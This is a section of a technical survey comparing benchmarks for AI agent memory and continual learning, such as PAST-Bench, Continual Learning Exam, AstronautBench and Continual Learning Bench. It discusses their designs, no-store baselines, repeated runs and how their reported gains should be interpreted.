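### Why recalling facts is a different test

Tests of conversational memory span several sessions, but they measure something narrower. *LongMemEval* (2024) asks a chat assistant questions about its past conversations. The questions test five abilities: finding information, combining it across sessions, reasoning about time, keeping up with changed facts, and declining to answer when the history is insufficient. As *Beyond Recall* (2026) points out, someone stated every fact that *LongMemEval* looks for in the conversation.

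In the invented export example, a recall test would ask which value agent A gave `row_cap`. An agent might answer correctly and still export an incomplete table, because nobody asks it that question when it begins an export. At that point, it has to recognize that a useful note might exist, find it and act on it. A recall test also supplies the history, so the agent never has to discover anything worth saving.

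*UTILMEM* (2026) found that systems with strong factual recall did not reliably use scattered facts well in a task, and that a few similar but irrelevant memories hurt performance substantially. *MemoryArena* (2026) gives agents multi-session tasks whose later parts depend on earlier ones, and leading memory methods had low success rates on them. *MemoryLake on MemoryArena* (2026) notes that recall tests don't directly measure whether remembered information changes later actions or remains useful as errors accumulate. A high score on a recall test such as LongMemEval is therefore weak evidence that a memory store would help a team solve more problems.

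### PAST-Bench: fresh sessions with and without saved material

*PAST-Bench* (Xue, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tests whether personal assistants get better at serving the same user. Its 204 short sessions form 26 families, each built around a shared rule, procedure or piece of information. The benchmark wipes the agent's context between sessions, so only the agent's saved material carries over.

A family starts with a session that measures performance before the agent could have learned anything. Learning sessions then supply the material, and evaluation sessions test whether the agent can use it on a new task without being given it again. Control sessions add distractions, outdated information or misleading procedures to catch shortcuts. The agent runs each evaluation session both with and without access to saved material, using the same model, instructions, tools and grader. Both conditions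 get the same number of attempts, and the difference in performance between them is $P_{\text{stateful}} - P_{\text{reset}}$.

The four kinds of family test different uses of a store. The last column gives the gain from saved material, averaged over seven models, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Kind of family | Families (sessions) | What the store can hold | What a later session requires | Average gain |
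|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 5 (41) | A fact or preference, such as a rule that outside observers must not receive the source notes of a meeting | Applying it without a reminder | 0.30 |
| Procedural reuse | 8 (64) | A procedure, such as how to group reports of the same server failure | Carrying it out on new cases | 0.10 |
| Information gathering | 6 (48) | A reference that the experimenters put there in advance | Looking it up before acting | 0.08 |
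| Update | 7 (51) | A correction, such as a software freeze that moved from 14 to 16 June | Using the new value and dropping the old one | 0.26 |

All seven models did better with saved material. The overall gain ranged from 0.13 for MiniMax-M2.7 to 0.24 for GPT-5.4, which went from 0.51 to 0.75. The largest gains came from the memory and update families, where the agent needs a fact or decision it can't work out, like the approved login module in Muku's test. Procedural reuse is closer to building up skill, and its gain was only a third as large. In the information-gathering families, the agent reads material it never wrote, so they test only the reading half of the cycle.

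The results depended on the agent program as well as the model. With MiniMax-M2.7, Hermes and nanobot both gained 0.13, but Agent-Zero lost 0.08. On the memory families, Agent-Zero scored 0.27 lower with its saved material than without it, although it had four times as much time per task as Hermes.

Xue and colleagues also check whether a gain came through the store, by scoring each agent on whether it saved the right material, retrieved it and applied it correctly. Hermes scored 0.64 and nanobot 0.57, although their gains were equal. They suggest deleting or corrupting individual notes as a stronger test, because a log of reads and writes can't prove that a note caused a success. Cloos and colleagues did this when they erased particular beliefs from their agents' notes.

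Comparing only the gaps can also favor a worse assistant, because the gap widens when the baseline gets worse. One change to Hermes blocked the agent from answering certain questions until it had consulted its saved material. The gap rose from 0.13 to 0.17, the largest of any version of Hermes on that model, but the score with saved material fell from 0.66 to 0.55. By subtraction, the score without saved material must have fallen further, from 0.53 to 0.38.

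Hermes+, a version with this change and four others, shows why repeated runs matter. Its average gain over three runs was 0.15 (standard deviation 0.06), compared with 0.13 (standard deviation 0.04) for plain Hermes. By the rule of thumb above, confirming a difference of 0.02 would take about 100 runs of each. Both versions scored 0.66 with saved material, and Hermes+ used about 2.5 times as many tokens. Xue and colleagues do not claim a stable overall improvement. It is also unclear how many runs their main results are based on. They describe those results as three-run averages, but an appendix lists three independent runs for only two configurations, both using MiniMax-M2.7.

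Coding agents wrote all the tasks and graders, and Xue and colleagues checked them. Each family is short and runs separately, so the benchmark can't show whether a store remains useful after hundreds of unrelated entries.

### Continual Learning Exam: ladders of five assignments

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) uses longer and more realistic work. More than 50 professionals wrote its 120 tasks, which cover 89 occupational roles. Each task consists of five related assignments, and an agent has to pass each one to reach the next. In one task, a chip-design team uses an old version of a processor core. The agent compares it with the latest version, investigates a faulty counter, adapts a fix to the old core, prepares a security review and writes a notice for customers. Later assignments reuse findings from earlier ones.

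Each level's checklist averages about 27 items, and a submission passes only if it satisfies every item. The agents worked through all 120 ladders in a fixed order with unchanged model weights, but their programs could carry notes and skills from one ladder to the next. In Trial 1, an agent had one submission per level. In Trial 2, an agent that failed learned which broad category of requirements it had missed, then revised its work and submitted once more.

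The experimenters tested 17 combinations of agent program and model. The table shows five of them, with the Trial 1 result before each arrow and the Trial 2 result after it.

| Agent program and model | Levels passed | Whole ladders passed (of 120) | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 | 42.2% → 47.7% | 24 → 28 | $411 → $721 |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 5 | 27.0% → 40.2% | 8 → 23 | $221 → $506 |
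| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.8% → 33.2% | 14 → 21 | $168 → $211 |
| Hermes, Hy3 | 20.3% → 27.3% | 5 → 12 | $8 → $16 |
| OpenClaw, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 11.3% → 10.0% | 4 → 4 | $32 → $48 |

Sixteen of the 17 combinations passed more levels in Trial 2, with a median gain of 5.3 percentage points. Agents could keep their notes in both trials, and Trial 2 added feedback and a second attempt, so these gains do not measure the effect of saved experience. The paper acknowledges that isolating that effect would take a matched run that resets the agent program before every task.

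The pass rates at successive levels don't show learning either. In Trial 1, Claude Opus 5 passed the first level of 79% of ladders and the fifth level of only 20%, but a failed level ends the ladder, and the levels the agent never reaches count as failures. An agent with a steady 73% chance of passing each level would also pass the fifth level of about 20% of ladders. Counting only the levels it reached, Opus passed 79%, 62%, 76%, 67% and 80%, from first to fifth. The lack of a steady decline, even though later levels have longer checklists, isn't good evidence of learning, because the ladders Opus was still climbing were probably the easier ones.

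Each combination had one complete run per trial. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, both agent programs passed one fewer first level in Trial 2 than in Trial 1, despite the extra attempt and feedback. This tiny drop shows that the difference between trials includes run-to-run variation.

Hermes passed more levels than OpenClaw with all six models tested on both, by an average of 9.6 points in Trial 1 and 11.4 in Trial 2. Such a consistent lead is unlikely to be due to chance. Better memory may have contributed, but the programs also differ in other ways, and neither ran without its saved material.

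### AstronautBench: eight loops in the same world

*AstronautBench* (Yu and Tian, 2026) uses the video game Outer Wilds. The player explores a small solar system for about 22 minutes before the sun explodes and the world resets. Only the player's knowledge carries over, and it lets the player take new routes. For instance, a player who has learned that jellyfish insulate against electricity can ride inside one to pass an electrical barrier.

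An agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol played eight loops with a knowledge base. Each record described something the agent had learned about a place, object or character, and pointed to the video frames that supported it. After every loop, Yu and Tian counted the places the agent had reached and the rumor facts (short clues in the ship's log) it had revealed. They also asked it 164 questions about the world and required it to cite evidence from its own play. A second agent on the same model played without the knowledge base and did not answer the questions.

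| Measure | With knowledge base, after loop 3 | With knowledge base, after loop 8 | Without knowledge base, after loop 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places reached | 44 | 57 | 47 |
| Rumor facts revealed | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| Records in the knowledge base | 618 | 1,046 | – |
| Correct answers (of 164) | 34 | 44 | – |
| Correct answers that the cited evidence supported | 21 | 26 | – |

The last row uses the stricter of two model judges. From loop 3 to loop 8, the knowledge base grew by 69% and the number of places rose from 44 to 57, but the agent revealed no new rumor facts. So whether the agent appears to have stopped improving depends on the measure. The count of places is cumulative, so part of its rise may reflect only more time spent exploring.

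The agent kept finding answers in old evidence. After loop 3, it gave 21 newly correct answers, and 12 of them cited only frames from earlier loops. This is another reason to keep raw records. But the agent may have known parts of the game from training, which could explain some of the correct answers that its evidence didn't support.

The agent with the knowledge base reached ten more places and revealed three more rumor facts than the one without it. The agent without the knowledge base took more actions, 3,347 against 2,509, so more activity doesn't explain the lead. But each condition had only one run, so one lucky route could account for much of the difference. The instructions also differed, since only the agent with the knowledge base was told that it would have to answer questions about the world.

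The second agent could look up frames from earlier loops, so it was not a true no-store baseline either. The comparison tests the value of adding written notes to a raw record. Yu and Tian say they can't attribute the difference in progress to the knowledge base alone. They also can't say why the rumor facts stopped. The cause could be poor planning, unreliable control of the character or too little time per loop.

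### Repeated runs with a matched baseline

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) addresses both limits more fully. In one of its six tasks, an agent answers 40 questions about a database with obscure table names and inconsistent formats, and scores higher if it needs fewer exploratory queries. Halfway through, the tables change, and some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

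Asawa and colleagues run each system with and without its earlier experience on the same questions. They repeat every task five times, potentially in different orders, and report the gain as a share of the improvement still available:

$$\hat g = \frac{\bar r_{\text{stateful}} - \bar r_{\text{stateless}}}{r_{\max} - \bar r_{\text{stateless}}}$$

Gain is the share of the possible improvement that a system achieves with experience, so a system that averages 0.4 without experience and 0.55 with it, on a task with a maximum of 1, has a gain of 25%. The best result was 25.4%, from Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history kept in context. The same model with a notepad gained 18.2%. ACE, a system that maintains a playbook of lessons, gained 8.6% and was the most expensive at $62.80 per full run. These results, like those from Liu's chains, favour full records over notes while the history is short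 enough to read.

Here too, the gain alone is not enough to judge a system. Asawa and colleagues also score every system against a common reference, and on that measure the notepad reached only 3.5%, compared with 22.3% for the full history. The notepad improved with experience but probably started from a much weaker baseline.

Other benchmarks measure learning over different spans. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) has agents replay unfamiliar games and compares several kinds of memory with a version that forgets everything between episodes. *EdgeBench* (2026) gives agents at least 12 hours on each of 134 tasks, with three trials per task and model. Agents did better working continuously than restarting independently, but they learned within one long run, so the result doesn't show what a new agent could inherit. Rankings in long runs can also reverse with a larger budget, as they did between CORAL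 and SLA.

### Which designs test a team's store

The table compares the four main designs.

| Feature | PAST-Bench | Continual Learning Exam | AstronautBench | Continual Learning Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context wiped between tasks | Yes | Left to the agent program | Between loops, but agents can request old frames | Depends on the system |
| No-store baseline | Yes | No | Partial, because the baseline can see old frames | Yes |
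| Equal attempts | Yes | No, Trial 2 adds an attempt | Yes, eight loops each | Yes |
| Unseen tasks | New tasks that share a rule or procedure | New assignments that build on earlier ones | No, the same world every loop | New questions about a shared environment |
| Repeated runs | Three for at least two configurations | One per trial | One per condition | Five |
| Costs counted | Tokens and time | Tokens, time and money | Loops, game time | Money |
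| Several agents sharing | No | No | No | No |

All four test only one agent's store, so they don't test, for example, whether one agent can understand another's notes or whether a mistake spreads between agents. Some smaller experiments test sharing with repeated runs. Abrahamsson and colleagues compared shared and private stores over 50 trials per condition, enough to estimate the effect of sharing on GPT-6 Astra's joint success at between 87 and 100 percentage points in their first implementation. *Revolutionizing Long-Term Memory in AI* compares one agent with ten and averages the results over eight repeats. The first experiment tests a single exchange within one short task, and the second pools experience from one kind of question.

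*CoMemBench* (2026) tests teams on richer work, but within a single workflow. Giving every worker the other workers' full context raised success on software tasks from 0% to 16%, but a score for keeping information within the task and state it belongs to fell from 89.4 to 71.9. A benchmark that counted only completed tasks would not have shown this drop.

PAST-Bench would need only a small change to test a shared store. One agent could go through the learning sessions, and a second agent could go through the evaluation sessions with either the first agent's store or no store. A third condition, in which the second agent uses a store it built itself from the same learning sessions, would show how much knowledge is lost in the handover.
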